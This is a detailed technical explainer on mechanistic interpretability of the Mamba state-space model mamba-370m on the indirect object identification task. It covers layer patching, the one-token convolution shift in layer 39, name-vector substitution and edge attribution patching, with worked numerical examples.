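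- All layers may read and write the residual stream in the same format, which they call a privileged basis. A later layer can then use the stream whether or not a given earlier layer has added to it.
- The model may use several formats, for example one before layer 0, another between layers 0 and 39, and a third from layer 39 to the output. Deleting a layer within one of these stretches would do little harm, but deleting layer 0 or 39 would leave the later layers with vectors in the wrong format.
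- Individual layers may be able to work with more than one format.

The second explanation would also account for why layers 0 and 39 can't be removed, but the deletion experiment is consistent with all three.

The result also depends on how narrow the task is. Muñoz, Yuan and Jain (2025), in *Mamba-Shedder*, used the same greedy procedure to shrink Mamba-2.8b, but chose which layers to delete by how well the model still predicted general text. Deleting 7 of the 64 layers lowered average accuracy on seven language benchmarks from 59.9% to 57.7%, and deleting 14, less than a quarter of the layers, lowered it to 53.8%.

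The two models differ in size, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that many of the layers mamba-370m doesn't need for IOI are useful for other text. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose which layers to delete by their effect on four sentence templates, and this procedure will readily discard a layer that matters for other text.

### Blocking the movement of information between tokens

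The first two experiments don't distinguish layers that move information between tokens from layers that only change the vector at each token. In the third, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for a small set of layers whose cross-talk between tokens is enough for the task. They first patched the input projection of every layer, which blocks all cross-talk specific to the clean prompt.

They then restored layers one at a time, each time choosing the layer that improved accuracy the most, until accuracy reached about 0.9. They repeated this search for each combination of corruption and template, and each search produced what they call a minimal cross-talk circuit.

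Layers 39 and 15 were in every one of these sets. The search always restored layer 39 first, and restoring it had a large effect. The earlier experiments tested only whether the model fails when a layer is damaged. Here, restoring layer 39 recovered much of the model's performance on the task while the convolutions and SSMs of all the other layers still ran on corrupted values. The clean name can still reach layer 39 because the residual stream carries each token's embedding past the blocked layers.

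The minimal sets may be incomplete, because this patch does not remove cross-talk common to both prompts. If "Daniel" replaces "Lucas" in the example prompt, "Lauren" and "Isaac" still occur twice, so a blocked layer can still connect their second mentions to their first. A layer that detects repeated names could therefore be essential to the task but missing from the minimal set for this corruption. Corruptions of n4 and n5 test such layers better, because they change which names are repeated.

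Muñoz and colleagues give a reason to take this caveat seriously. When they removed only the SSM from 16 of Mamba-2.8b's 64 layers, average accuracy fell to 49.8%, lower than when they deleted 14 whole layers. The recurrence therefore matters in many layers on ordinary text. A layer whose cross-talk seems unnecessary for IOI may still move information that both prompts share.

The sets may also omit layers that process information after it has arrived. If layer 15 brings information about the first "Lauren" to the position of the second, a later layer can compare the two at that position. Blocking the later layer's cross-talk doesn't fully prevent the comparison, because its gate still receives clean values.

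The searches were also greedy, so they may not have found the smallest possible sets. A greedy search can miss a layer that helps only in combination with another, because at every step it may choose layers that help a little on their own. A set that works also may not be the only one. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, which studies a different behaviour in Mamba-2, describes its causal localisation as "non-unique" in its subtitle. The evidence for layers 39 and 15 is stronger than for the other members of any one set, because separate searches on different corruptions and templates all selected them.

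### Layers 0 and 15

Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the minimal sets, even though it was one of the two most important layers in both other experiments. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that in most cases layer 0 changes a name's vector at the name's own position, and other layers move the information between positions. Patching layer 0's whole input or deleting its output destroys this change, while blocking its cross-talk between positions should leave it intact.

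The cross-talk patch leaves only the gate clean. If the model reaches 0.9 without restoring layer 0, it can also do without the clean main path for processing within each token position. Either the gate supplies most of what the later layers need from layer 0, or those layers can partly make up for the loss.

The experiments also measure success differently. A patch can greatly lower the normalized logit difference and still leave the right name ranked above the wrong one. So a layer can look important in the first experiment but unnecessary in a search that stops at 90% accuracy.

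Researchers suspect that the first layer of a transformer combines the tokens of a multi-token word, which requires cross-talk between tokens. The minimal sets suggest that layer 0 of mamba-370m does something else. But every name in the prompts is a single token, so the model may have this ability and not need it for this task.

Layer 15 presents the opposite problem. Its cross-talk was in every minimal set, but it didn't stand out when the researchers patched or deleted one layer at a time. One possible explanation is that other layers in the intact model can move the same information, so losing layer 15 alone does little damage. When all of these layers are blocked, the search has to restore at least one, and layer 15 may be the most useful. The experiments don't test this explanation.

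The results also don't show what information layer 15 moves, or between which tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note that layer 15 also stands out in their attribution scores, and they recommend studying it further. They list the cross-talk before layer 39 among their open questions.

### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call layer 39 a bottleneck, meaning that information the model needs for the answer has to pass through it. The model need not solve the task there. Earlier layers might already have marked "Lauren" and "Isaac" as repeated, so that layer 39 only carries the unmarked name to the last token. Or layer 39 might hold all the names and select which one to output. Damaging the layer would ruin the answer in both cases.

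Some evidence suggests that different layers do different parts of the task. Every minimal set includes layer 15's cross-talk, and the vectors for the repeated names seem to differ from those for first mentions before they enter layer 39's memory. Eight more layers then turn layer 39's output into a prediction, and the study also leaves open how they do so.

The three experiments don't establish that the model chooses the name in layer 39. Readers could easily infer this from a survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), which describes the model as performing "key operations" in that layer's hidden state.

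Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use "bottleneck" to mean a layer that forces varied information through a small part of its parameters, independent of any particular task. Using ordinary text, they looked for such a layer in mamba-130m and identified layer 20. They traced the effect largely to the constant b in the formula for the step size Δ_t. Disabling that constant changed 45% of the model's predictions.

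Mohan and colleagues found similar bottlenecks in larger models. In their conference slides, they place the one in mamba-370m at layer 40 of 48, and those in five model sizes at between 83% and 90% of the model's depth. They number the layers of mamba-130m from 0, and if they do the same for mamba-370m, layer 40 is the one just after layer 39.

Layer 39 may therefore matter for IOI only because Mamba models depend heavily on their late layers for everything. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) also reports that influence is concentrated in later layers. By its measure, the last third of mamba-130m's layers has up to 11 times the influence of the first third.

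Layer 39 must carry information about the particular names, because swapping "Lucas" for "Daniel" in its input changes the answer even though the layer's general functions are still working on a normal input. Deleting the layer also makes the model fail, but that could be because the model depends on it for general processing. In mamba-130m, the layer that matters most for a task isn't always the general bottleneck. Wang and colleagues at Fudan found that induction depends mainly on the SSM state in layer 17 and less on layer 20, the bottleneck.

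## How the convolution moves each name one token forward

In mamba-370m, the SSM in layer 39 stores each name one token late, so "Lucas" enters its memory when the model processes the next token, "and". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso traced this shift to the layer's short convolution, which moves the name forward before the recurrence begins. Wang and colleagues at Fudan found the same timing in mamba-130m.

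### A clue in layer 39's memory

At each token i, the SSM adds B_i x_i to its memory. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared this contribution with the whole memory h_j after every other token j. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors a and b point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. If a token's contribution stays similar to the memory over many later tokens, the layer has probably kept it. Such contributions appear as lines in the plots. The pattern varied with the names in the prompt, but the lines that stood out belonged to the token after each name rather than the name itself.

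The researchers warn against relying heavily on these plots because they aren't causal. Suppose the memory has only two numbers and the token "and" adds (3, 0) to it. A later token then erases the memory and writes (2, 0). The similarity between the contribution from "and" and the new memory is 1, although nothing from "and" remains. Even a contribution that remains may not affect the answer, since C_t may keep it out of the layer's output. The plots also compare each contribution with the memory at earlier tokens, before the layer had processed the contributing token, so any similarity there must come from something other than storage.

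### Which layer moves the name?

A line that appears one token late has two possible explanations. An earlier layer may have copied "Lucas" into the residual stream at "and", where layer 39 reads it. Or "Lucas" may still be at its own position when it reaches layer 39, and that layer's convolution then moves it to "and".

The convolution's output at "and" is a sum with one term for each slice. Slice 0 takes its value from "and", and slice −1 takes its value from the token before. The effect should therefore appear in the slice 0 term if an earlier layer has already moved the name, and in the slice −1 term if layer 39 moves it.

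An example with one channel and invented numbers illustrates the difference. In "Isaac, Lucas and Lauren", the channel's values before the convolution are 1 at "Isaac", 0.5 at the comma, 2 at "Lucas", −0.4 at "and" and 1.5 at "Lauren". The filter weights are 0.1 for slice 0, 0.9 for slice −1, 0.2 for slice −2 and 0 for slice −3, and the constant is 0.

| Current token | Slice −2 | Slice −1 | Slice 0 | Sum | SSM input, after the SiLU |
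|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 (Isaac) | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 (comma) | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 (Lucas) | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| and | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 (comma) | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 (Lucas) | 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.04 (and) | 1.86 | 1.61 |
| Lauren | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 (Lucas) | 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.36 (and) | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 (Lauren) | 0.19 | 0.10 |

"Lucas" contributes 0.2 to the sum at its own token, 1.8 at "and" and 0.4 at "Lauren". At "and", this channel therefore passes the SSM a number that comes almost entirely from "Lucas".

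Suppose the corrupted prompt has "Daniel" in place of "Lucas", with a value of −1 in this channel. Patching slice −1 at "and" replaces 0.9 × 2 with 0.9 × (−1). The sum falls from 1.86 to −0.84, and the SSM input falls from 1.61 to −0.25. Patching slice 0 at "and" changes nothing, because the channel's value there is −0.4 in both runs. That patch would have an effect only if an earlier layer had already moved information about the name to "and".

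Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran this test on layer 39, patching one slice at one token position at a time. The effect on the normalized logit difference came from slice −1 at the token after the changed name, which supports the explanation that layer 39 moves the name itself.

The information about the name's identity that affects the answer reaches layer 39 at the name's own position. Earlier layers, such as layer 15, may still move other information between tokens.

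The slice patch also covers every channel at once, and some channels may store names without delay. The result means only that the answer depends little on those channels.

### Further evidence from mamba-370m

When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso overwrote layer 39's SSM state with its value from the corrupted run, the answer changed only if they did so at the token after the changed name or later. Overwriting the state at "Lucas" has little effect on the answer because the convolution brings in the clean name at the next token. This supports the one-token delay but doesn't identify the layer that moves the name, since the state would look the same if an earlier layer had moved it.

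The researchers also ran the ACDC search with each convolution slice as a separate connection, and they report that the search reproduced the shift in layer 39. They didn't separate the connections by token position in this run, so it can show that the answer depends on a particular slice, but not at which positions in the sentence.

The slice experiment is evidence that the SSM uses the name only at the next token, and not at the name's own position as well. The researchers could also change the model's answer by substituting another name's averaged vector at the next token alone, which also supports this.

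Because of the shift, a knockout at "Lucas" in layer 39 would remove almost none of the information about the name. To cut the link between the name and the last token in that layer, a researcher has to apply the knockout one token later.

### Longer names and other entities

When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tried names that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, the line in the similarity plots always appeared at the second token. At that position the convolution can use both tokens of a two-token name, but a three-token name is not yet complete. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that other layers may handle multi-token names.

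The researchers also saw lines after entities other than names, so the shift isn't a special mechanism for people's names and may not be specific to IOI. The evidence for both observations is weaker than for single-token names because it comes from the similarity plots, and they report no slice patching for these cases.

### The unused slice

The convolution is designed to reach back three tokens, as Phylliida's documentation for *Mamba Lens* describes. But Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the weights of slice −3 are always zero, so in practice it reaches back only two. The model would therefore need at least seven layers, instead of five, to move "Lucas" the fourteen tokens to the end of the prompt by convolution alone.

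The researchers think a bug in the Mamba training code is the likely cause. This is plausible, since training adjusts each weight separately and would be unlikely to bring a whole slice to exactly zero. However, they don't identify the faulty code, and nobody seems to have publicly confirmed or refuted their explanation.

Wang and colleagues' study of mamba-130m doesn't settle the matter. They write the convolution as a combination of four tokens, and in their induction experiments they patched the inputs for the current token and the two before it. They report no result for the token three back, which slice −3 would use.

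A missing fourth weight could easily go unnoticed if it has little effect on performance, and *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) provides some evidence that the effect is small. The paper adds parts of Mamba-2 to linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute and can also run as a recurrence, and measures how much each part helps. A convolution over two tokens, the current one and the one before, significantly improved the model. Widening it to three or four tokens brought only small further gains, and the final design uses two. These models were trained from scratch with narrow filters, so the comparison with mamba-370m is indirect.

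The unused slice is also relevant to how the model distinguishes repeated names from first mentions. In layer 39, the vectors for n4 and n5 differ from those for n1 to n3. One possible reason is that the convolution mixes in the full stop before the second sentence, which would mark the names after it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso reject this explanation for n5 because the convolution can't reach back from n5 to the full stop. They conclude that an earlier layer must have moved information between tokens.

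For n5, the convolution couldn't cover the full stop even if slice −3 worked. In ". Lauren and Isaac gave", "Isaac" enters the memory at "gave", four tokens after the full stop. "Lauren" enters at "and", only two tokens after it, so the convolution could supply the full stop for n4. But one of the four templates has a comma there instead ("arrived at the office, Lauren and"). In that template, the convolution covers a comma, a name and "and", as it does after n2, so punctuation can't distinguish n4 from n2.

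### The same timing in mamba-130m

In Wang and colleagues' IOI experiment with two-name sentences, patching the SSM input changed the logit difference only at tokens directly after one of the names, such as "and" after "Brandon". They report the experiment in an appendix, describe it as an early investigation, and don't cite the mamba-370m study.

| | Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | Wang and colleagues |
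|---|---|---|
| Model | mamba-370m, 48 layers | mamba-130m, 24 layers |
| Prompts | three names | two names |
| Corruption | one name position changed | both names replaced throughout |
| Value patched | one convolution slice in layer 39 | the whole SSM input, in every layer |
| Spread of the change | through all later components | not through the SSMs of other layers |
| Measure | normalized logit difference | change in the logit difference |
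| Finding | the name comes from the token before, through slice −1 | the name enters the memory at the next token |

The timing is the same despite these differences in method, which is reassuring. The two-name prompts are also less of a problem here than in a study of how the model chooses the answer. The experiment tests when the model stores the names, and even a model that relied on a crude rule would need to store them.

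Unlike the slice experiment, the mamba-130m IOI experiment can't show whether "Brandon" reached "and" through slice −1 in that layer or an earlier layer had already moved it there. The SSM input at "and" is the result of the whole convolution, so it would contain the name in either case. Wang and colleagues attribute the shift to the local convolution because of their induction experiments, where they found the same delay and patched the convolution's inputs separately.

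Although separate teams ran the two studies, their results are not fully independent, because both models come from Gu and Dao. If the shift came from a peculiarity of that training, such as the suspected bug, it would probably appear in both models. Neither study tests IOI in a Mamba model trained by anyone else.

### Why the shift occurs

The architecture doesn't require a delay, because slice 0 gives the SSM direct access to the current token, so the layer could write a name into memory immediately. Wang and colleagues note this and say they don't know why the mechanism forms or what it is for. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also leave the question to future work.

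For a name split into three tokens, the line comes after the first token. It would come after the last if the layer stored only complete names, so this is evidence against the idea that the delay is there for the next token to show whether a name is complete.

Later work explains parts of the convolution's role, but not why it moves each name one token forward. According to the blog post *Understanding The Convolutional Layer in State Space Models* (2025), designers kept the four-token filter across several recent language models "without much explanation". The post interprets the filter as a small state-space model whose memory holds the last few tokens in order. At each step, the recurrence shifts every entry back one place, drops the oldest and adds the current token at the front. The filter outputs a weighted sum of these entries.

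On this view, a Mamba layer has a short exact memory followed by a long compressed one, and the shift means that layer 39 copies names into the long memory from the second slot of the short one, which holds the previous token. The post explains how the layer can do this, but not why training would lead it to use the second slot rather than the first. *2Mamba2Furious* measured a gain from a two-token filter, which shows that access to the previous token is useful, but a model could have that access and still store each name at its own position.

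## How names are stored in layer 39 and reach the last token

Layer 39 of mamba-370m writes each name into its memory at the token after the name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced one name's vector with another's at that token to find out what form the stored name takes. They then traced the stored name to the end of the prompt, where layer 39 passes it to later layers.

### Exchanging one name for another

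The researchers ran the model on a large set of IOI prompts and saved layer 39's SSM input at the token after each name. For each combination of name and position, they averaged 50 to 100 of these vectors, so "Daniel" has five averages, one for each position from n1 to n5. Averaging should remove most of what is specific to any one sentence and leave what the examples share, which is the name and its position.

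They used the averages in two ways. Suppose they want the model to answer "Daniel" to the example prompt, where the right answer is "Lucas".

- Replace: overwrite the SSM input at the "and" after "Lucas" with the average for "Daniel".
- Subtract and add: keep the vector from the prompt, subtract the average for "Lucas" and add the average for "Daniel".

The prompt text doesn't change, so "Daniel" never appears in it, and the residual stream still carries "Lucas" past layer 39. The researchers counted a substitution as successful if the new name's logit was higher than the original name's. As with the logit difference, a third name may sometimes have scored higher than both. The replace method worked "adequately", in their words, and the subtract-and-add method succeeded more than 95% of the time.

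The real vectors have 2,048 entries, but two are enough to show how the methods differ. Let the average be (3, 1) for "Lucas" and (1, 3) for "Daniel", and let the vector in this particular prompt be (3.5, 0.6). It differs from the "Lucas" average by (0.5, −0.4) because of the other words in the prompt. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Method | Calculation | New SSM input |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | the average for "Daniel" | (1, 3) |
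| Subtract and add | (3.5, 0.6) − (3, 1) + (1, 3) | (1.5, 2.6) |

The replace method discards the (0.5, −0.4) that came from the rest of the prompt, while the subtract-and-add method keeps it. Keeping it helps only if the other words would have shifted "Daniel" in the same way as "Lucas". If they would have shifted "Daniel" by (−0.5, 0.4) instead, the model would really have produced (0.5, 3.4). The subtract-and-add result is then twice as far from that vector as the average is, so the replace method should work better.

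In the experiment, subtracting and adding worked better. This suggests that the name and the rest of the prompt contribute roughly independently to the vector, and that the model uses some of what the rest of the prompt contributes.

The technique is related to contrastive activation addition, which steers a model by adding the difference between two averaged activations. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note that Paulo and colleagues had already shown that this kind of steering works on Mamba.

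### Is the representation linear?

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that layer 39's SSM represents names linearly. The idea comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) summarises as the claim that language models encode many concepts as directions or low-dimensional subspaces. For names, it would mean that changing "Lucas" to "Daniel" adds the same vector in every sentence. In the example above, that vector is (−2, 2).

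The architecture doesn't guarantee that the contributions of a name and a neighbouring word simply add up, because the SSM input comes after the SiLU. Suppose that before the SiLU a channel receives 2 from one name and −2 from another, and that a neighbouring word adds 1. With the first name, the neighbouring word raises the SSM input from 1.76 to 2.86. With the second, it changes the input only from −0.24 to −0.27. In such a channel, the effect of the neighbouring word depends on the name. The success of the subtract-and-add method therefore shows that in the trained model the contributions add up at least closely enough to determine which of two names scores higher.

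The researchers expected a linear representation for a different reason: a single layer adds information to its memory and removes it by a mechanism that is linear in h. The recurrence, h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t, is linear in h for given values of A_t and B_t, so doubling the old memory doubles the part of it that the layer keeps.

But the same equation isn't linear in the SSM input, because A_t and B_t both depend on it. In the notation of Ensign and Paulo, the amount that channel e adds to its memory is

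write = Δ_(t,e) × (W_B x_t) × x_(t,e)

and the step size Δ_(t,e) is itself a nonlinear function of x_t. The name's vector thus enters the formula three times.

For example, suppose there are two channels with one memory number each, the step size is fixed at 1, and W_B x_t is the sum of the two entries of x_t. The first channel then writes (x_1 + x_2) × x_1, which is 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). For the sum of those inputs, (1, 1), it writes 2, although the two separate writes add up to 1. Doubling (1, 1) to (2, 2) quadruples the amount written, from 2 to 8.

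The substitution experiment can't detect this nonlinearity. If layer 39 receives a vector close to the one "Daniel" normally produces, it will write what it normally writes for "Daniel", whether or not the write is linear. The result is good evidence for additive name directions at the SSM input, but determining how the memory represents the names would need a similar test on the SSM state.

The substitution changes both the content of the write and its strength, so it also leaves open which of them matters. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found that strength alone can determine whether a model retrieves something. They had two models based on Mamba-2, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, find one person's number in a phone book, and named the person before the list. In one version, the word "target" marked the right entry.

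Yarden and colleagues copied only the step sizes for the phone number's tokens, about ten in all, from the marked version into the unmarked one. Accuracy rose almost to the marked version's level. Copying them in the other direction lowered accuracy to the unmarked version's level. Multiplying the step sizes at those tokens by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

Those models and that task differ from mamba-370m and IOI, and the researchers changed the step sizes in every layer rather than one. Still, swapping names in layer 39 might work partly through the step size. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tried to visualise how the step size adds and removes information but didn't find the results very insightful.

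A more direct test is possible because Phylliida's MambaLens has separate hooks for the step size, B and C. A researcher could insert the "Daniel" vector as the content to store while holding those three at their values for "Lucas". If the model still answered "Daniel", the content alone would be enough to produce that answer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't report this experiment.

### First and second mentions

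Each name has a separate average for each position, so the researchers could also test whether position matters. They inserted averages from one position at another, for example the average for "Daniel" as n1 in place of "Lucas" as n2. They found that the averages for n1, n2 and n3 are interchangeable, but those for n4 and n5 are much less compatible with the rest.

The first result is a little surprising because language models often seem to track entities by their order. *Slot Machines* (2026) mentions earlier reports of models that attach a label such as "first entity" to several words so they can find one of the words from another. GPT-2 small also relies more on the position of the repeated name than on its identity. If mamba-370m attached such labels to the names in the opening list, inserting an average from n1 at n2 would produce a list with two names labeled first and none labeled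 second, and we might expect the model to make more errors.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest two explanations and leave the choice between them to future work. The IOI circuit may not store the position of the first three names, or it may store it and other parts of the model may correct or work around a wrong label. The first explanation is simpler, and the second resembles the backup behaviour that researchers found in GPT-2.

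In the subtract-and-add method, the researchers say they subtract the current name's average, but not whether that average comes from n1 or n2. The difference matters if each average is the sum of a name part and a position part. If they change "Lucas" to "Daniel" at n2 by subtracting the n1 average for "Lucas" and adding the n1 average for "Daniel", the position parts cancel and the vector keeps its n2 position label. If they subtract the n2 average for "Lucas" instead, the new vector carries the n1 label.

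If the labels cancel, success at n2 would show that the name part is the same in both positions, but the model could still be storing position. The replace method avoids this problem because it always brings in the label of the position the average came from. The researchers plotted the results of both methods and drew a single conclusion from them.

The results for n4 and n5 need more care because the researchers tested those positions differently. At n1, n2 or n3, they replace the answer with a new name and check whether the model prefers the new name. This wouldn't work at n5, because the prompt would then have two names that appear in the opening list and never again, so they insert the original answer instead. In the example prompt, putting "Lucas" at n5 should change the answer to "Isaac".

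The substitution at n5 has to make the model reject a name, while the one at n2 has to make it produce a name. A lower success rate at n5 could just mean that rejection is harder to induce. A fairer comparison makes the substitution at the same position each time and changes only where the average came from. For instance, the n5 and n1 averages for "Daniel" can each replace "Lucas" at n2, so the test is the same for both.

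It would make sense for the model to store second mentions differently, because in this task a repeated name is not the answer. The layer could, for example, add a name's vector at the first mention and subtract it at the second. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "Isaac", (0, 1) for "Lucas" and (1, 1) for "Lauren". If the layer's memory does not decay, it holds their sum, (2, 2), after the opening list. Subtracting "Lauren" and "Isaac" in the second sentence leaves (0, 1), the vector for "Lucas".

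Under this scheme, inserting an n5 average at n2 would subtract a name that should be added, so the substitution would fail. Nobody has tested whether layer 39 works this way. It could instead mark repeated names in some other form, and the last token or later layers could then exclude them.

### Have earlier layers already marked the repeated names?

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso infer from the difference between first and second mentions that layers before 39 must move information between tokens. Layer 39 computes its SSM input before the recurrence, so it can't compare a name with what is already in its memory at that point. Within the layer, only the convolution can make the SSM input depend on other tokens. If the convolution can't distinguish a second mention from a first one, the difference must come from an earlier layer.

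At n5, the convolution can't reach the full stop before the second sentence, so they conclude that it can't distinguish n5 from n3.

This last step is doubtful because the averaged vectors come from the token after each name, where the convolution covers the name and the words immediately before and after it.

| Name | Word before (slice −2) | Word after (slice 0) |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | a comma, "Afterwards", "When" or "Friends" | a comma |
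| n2 | a comma | "and" |
| n3 | "and" | "went" or "arrived" |
| n4 | a full stop, or a comma in the template with "When" | "and" |
| n5 | "and" | "gave" |

Both n3 and n5 follow "and", but different verbs come after them, so the convolution could distinguish the two by the verb alone. The researchers' claim would be right for vectors at the name's own token, where in both cases the convolution covers another name, "and" and the name itself.

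The experiment on the convolution slices showed that the effect of changing a name comes through slice −1, and that patching slice 0 does little. This doesn't rule out a role for the verb, because "gave" is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching slice 0 at that token leaves the word's own contribution unchanged.

The inference is partly supported by the fact that the averages for n1 to n3 are interchangeable, even though a comma follows n1, "and" follows n2, and a verb follows n3. A different following token is therefore not enough to make an average unusable. The convolution could explain why n5 is different only if "gave" affected the vector in a way that "went", "and" and the comma don't.

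In ordinary text, as in these prompts, the person named just before "gave" is the giver, and people seldom give things to themselves. A model could have learned during training to treat a name in that position as an unlikely recipient. It would then handle n5 correctly without detecting that the name occurs twice.

The verb can't explain why n4 is incompatible with n2, because "and" follows both names. The full stop before n4 could explain it, except in the template with "When", which has a comma there. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't report results by template, but averages from this template alone would be a much cleaner test. If n4 were still incompatible with n2, the words within reach of the convolution couldn't be the reason, and an earlier layer must have supplied the difference.

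This argument is incomplete, but other results make the researchers' conclusion likely. The cross-talk of layer 15 was in every minimal set. The researchers also ran a version of edge attribution patching that scores each connection separately at each token. In the circuit it found, layers 31, 32 and 34 connect to layer 39 at the "and" after n4, but not at n4 itself.

The word "and" is the same in both prompts, so if the output of layer 31 at "and" affects the answer, earlier cross-talk must have brought information about the names to that token. This information enters layer 39 at "and", where that layer stores n4. The evidence is weaker for n5, which the layer stores at "gave", because the circuit has no corresponding connections there.

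None of this shows what the information is. It could be a mark that "Lauren" has occurred before, or the identity of "Lauren" moved one token ahead by another route. There is good evidence that earlier layers move information about names between tokens, but the idea that they use it to mark the repeated names is a plausible guess.

### From the memory to the last token

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched layer 39's SSM state one token at a time, and the patch still changed the answer at the last token of the prompt.

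No token follows the last one, so patching the state there can change only layer 39's output at that token. If the layer had already passed the name on at an earlier token, such as "office", and later layers relied on that copy, corrupting the state at the last token would have made little difference.

In the example prompt, "Lucas" enters the layer's memory at "and", so it has to last thirteen tokens, until the final "to". At each of those tokens, the layer multiplies its old memory by the factors in A_t. If a factor is 0.99 every time, 88% of the stored value remains at the end. With a factor of 0.9, 25% remains, and with 0.5, about one part in 8,000 remains. The channels that carry the name therefore probably keep their factors close to 1 over those tokens.

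By then the memory also contains the other names. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes one way a Mamba layer can read one stored item and ignore the rest. Leaving forgetting aside, the memory is a sum of terms, each a stored value multiplied by the vector B from the token where the layer wrote it. When a later token reads the memory, each value is multiplied by the product of its own B and the later token's C. B acts like a label on the stored item, and C like a query for a particular label.

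For example, if a channel stores the value 2 for "Isaac" with B = (1, 0) and the value 3 for "Lucas" with B = (0, 1), its memory is (2, 3). A token with C = (0, 1) reads 3, the value for "Lucas", and a token with C = (1, 0) reads 2. If the channel then stores the value 1 for "Lauren" with B = (0.7, 0.7), the memory becomes (2.7, 3.7), and a token with C = (0, 1) reads 3.7, of which 0.7 comes from "Lauren". Only two labels can be perpendicular when the memory has two numbers, so a third name interferes with the others. In mamba-370m, each channel has 16 numbers, which leaves room for more perpendicular labels.

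This mechanism depends on B varying with the input, which also makes the write nonlinear. It is not known whether layer 39 uses the mechanism to pick out the unrepeated name. The circuit from the attribution patching shows that, besides its memory, layer 39 has input at the last token from seven earlier layers (28, 29, 30, 33, 35, 37 and 38) that depends on the names. That input could influence C, and so affect which name the layer reads. It could also enter the memory at the last token, in which case part of the effect of patching the state there wouldn't come from names stored earlier.

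Patching the state shows that layer 39 delivers information about the answer at the last token, but the layer might also deliver it at other tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore patched the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, again one token at a time, and found that only the patch at the last token changed the answer.

This test could miss information that the layer passes on at several earlier tokens at once, since patching one token would leave the others intact. The circuit from attribution patching gave some reason to suspect this, because 13 of its 18 connections out of layer 39 are at tokens other than the last. Seven of those are at "gave", and the rest are at the first three names, the full stop, the "and" after n4 and the object. However, their attribution scores were very low.

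When the researchers then removed all 13 connections together, the circuit's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.8% and its normalized logit difference fell from 0.877 to 0.873. They suggest that the connections are mostly spurious, or that removing them triggers backup behaviour. Backup behaviour seems less likely here than in the intact model, because the connections outside the circuit already carried corrupted values and couldn't have made up for the loss.

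The five remaining connections, all at the last token, lead to layers 43, 45, 46 and 47 and directly to the model's final output. They were enough for nearly all of the circuit's performance. Layer 39 may still do work at the earlier tokens that this test can't detect because it is the same for both prompts.

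## How sparse the automatically found circuits are

Besides testing layer 39, which they had chosen in advance, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran automatic searches over the whole of mamba-370m to find which connections between layers the IOI task depends on. With the embedding, the 48 layers and the final output as nodes, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible connections, or edges. Counting each edge separately at each of the 20 tokens in a prompt gives 24,500. The researchers describe the circuits they found as sparse, meaning that most of the possible edges are absent.

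### Estimating all the edges at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids a separate run for every edge by estimating the effects from gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced the method for transformers. It scores the edge from layer i to layer j as

score = (corrupted output_i − output_i) · ∇_j

where ∇_j is the gradient at layer j's input. For each entry of that input, the gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes as the entry changes.

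Suppose layer 10 contributes (0.4, 1.0) to two entries of layer 20's input in the clean run and (−0.1, 1.2) in the corrupted run, a change of (−0.5, 0.2). If the gradient at those entries is (0.4, −0.5), the edge's score is −0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.3. EAP therefore estimates that patching this edge would lower the normalized logit difference by 0.3.

A layer's input is a sum, so one gradient per layer is enough for all the edges that enter that layer. Syed and colleagues need two forward passes to get the clean and corrupted outputs, and one backward pass to get all the gradients.

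EAP recovered the known circuit better than ACDC on two of the three tasks for which earlier studies had already worked out a circuit. But on a task about completing Python documentation, its scores agreed only weakly with the effects of actually patching each edge (R² = 0.27). On average, EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. It seems to be better at identifying which edges matter than at measuring how much.

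### Averaging the gradient

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing one name with another can change a layer's output a lot. Suppose the score is 1 − α² when a fraction α of a patch is applied. The full patch lowers the score from 1 to 0, so its true effect is −1. The slope is −2α, so an estimate from the clean end (α = 0) is 0, which misses the edge, and an estimate from the corrupted end (α = 1) is −2, twice the true effect.

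Integrated gradients address this by averaging the slope at several points along the way. At α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the slopes are 0, −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2, and their average is −1, the true effect. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso recommend 5 to 10 points. At each one they apply part of the patch:

patched input_j = input_j − α × (output_i − corrupted output_i)

(The plus sign printed inside the brackets must be a mistake, because α = 1 should give the ordinary patch.) They apply the partial patch to every edge at the same time, so each slope is measured while the other edges are also partly patched. An edge's score can therefore still differ from the effect of patching that edge alone.

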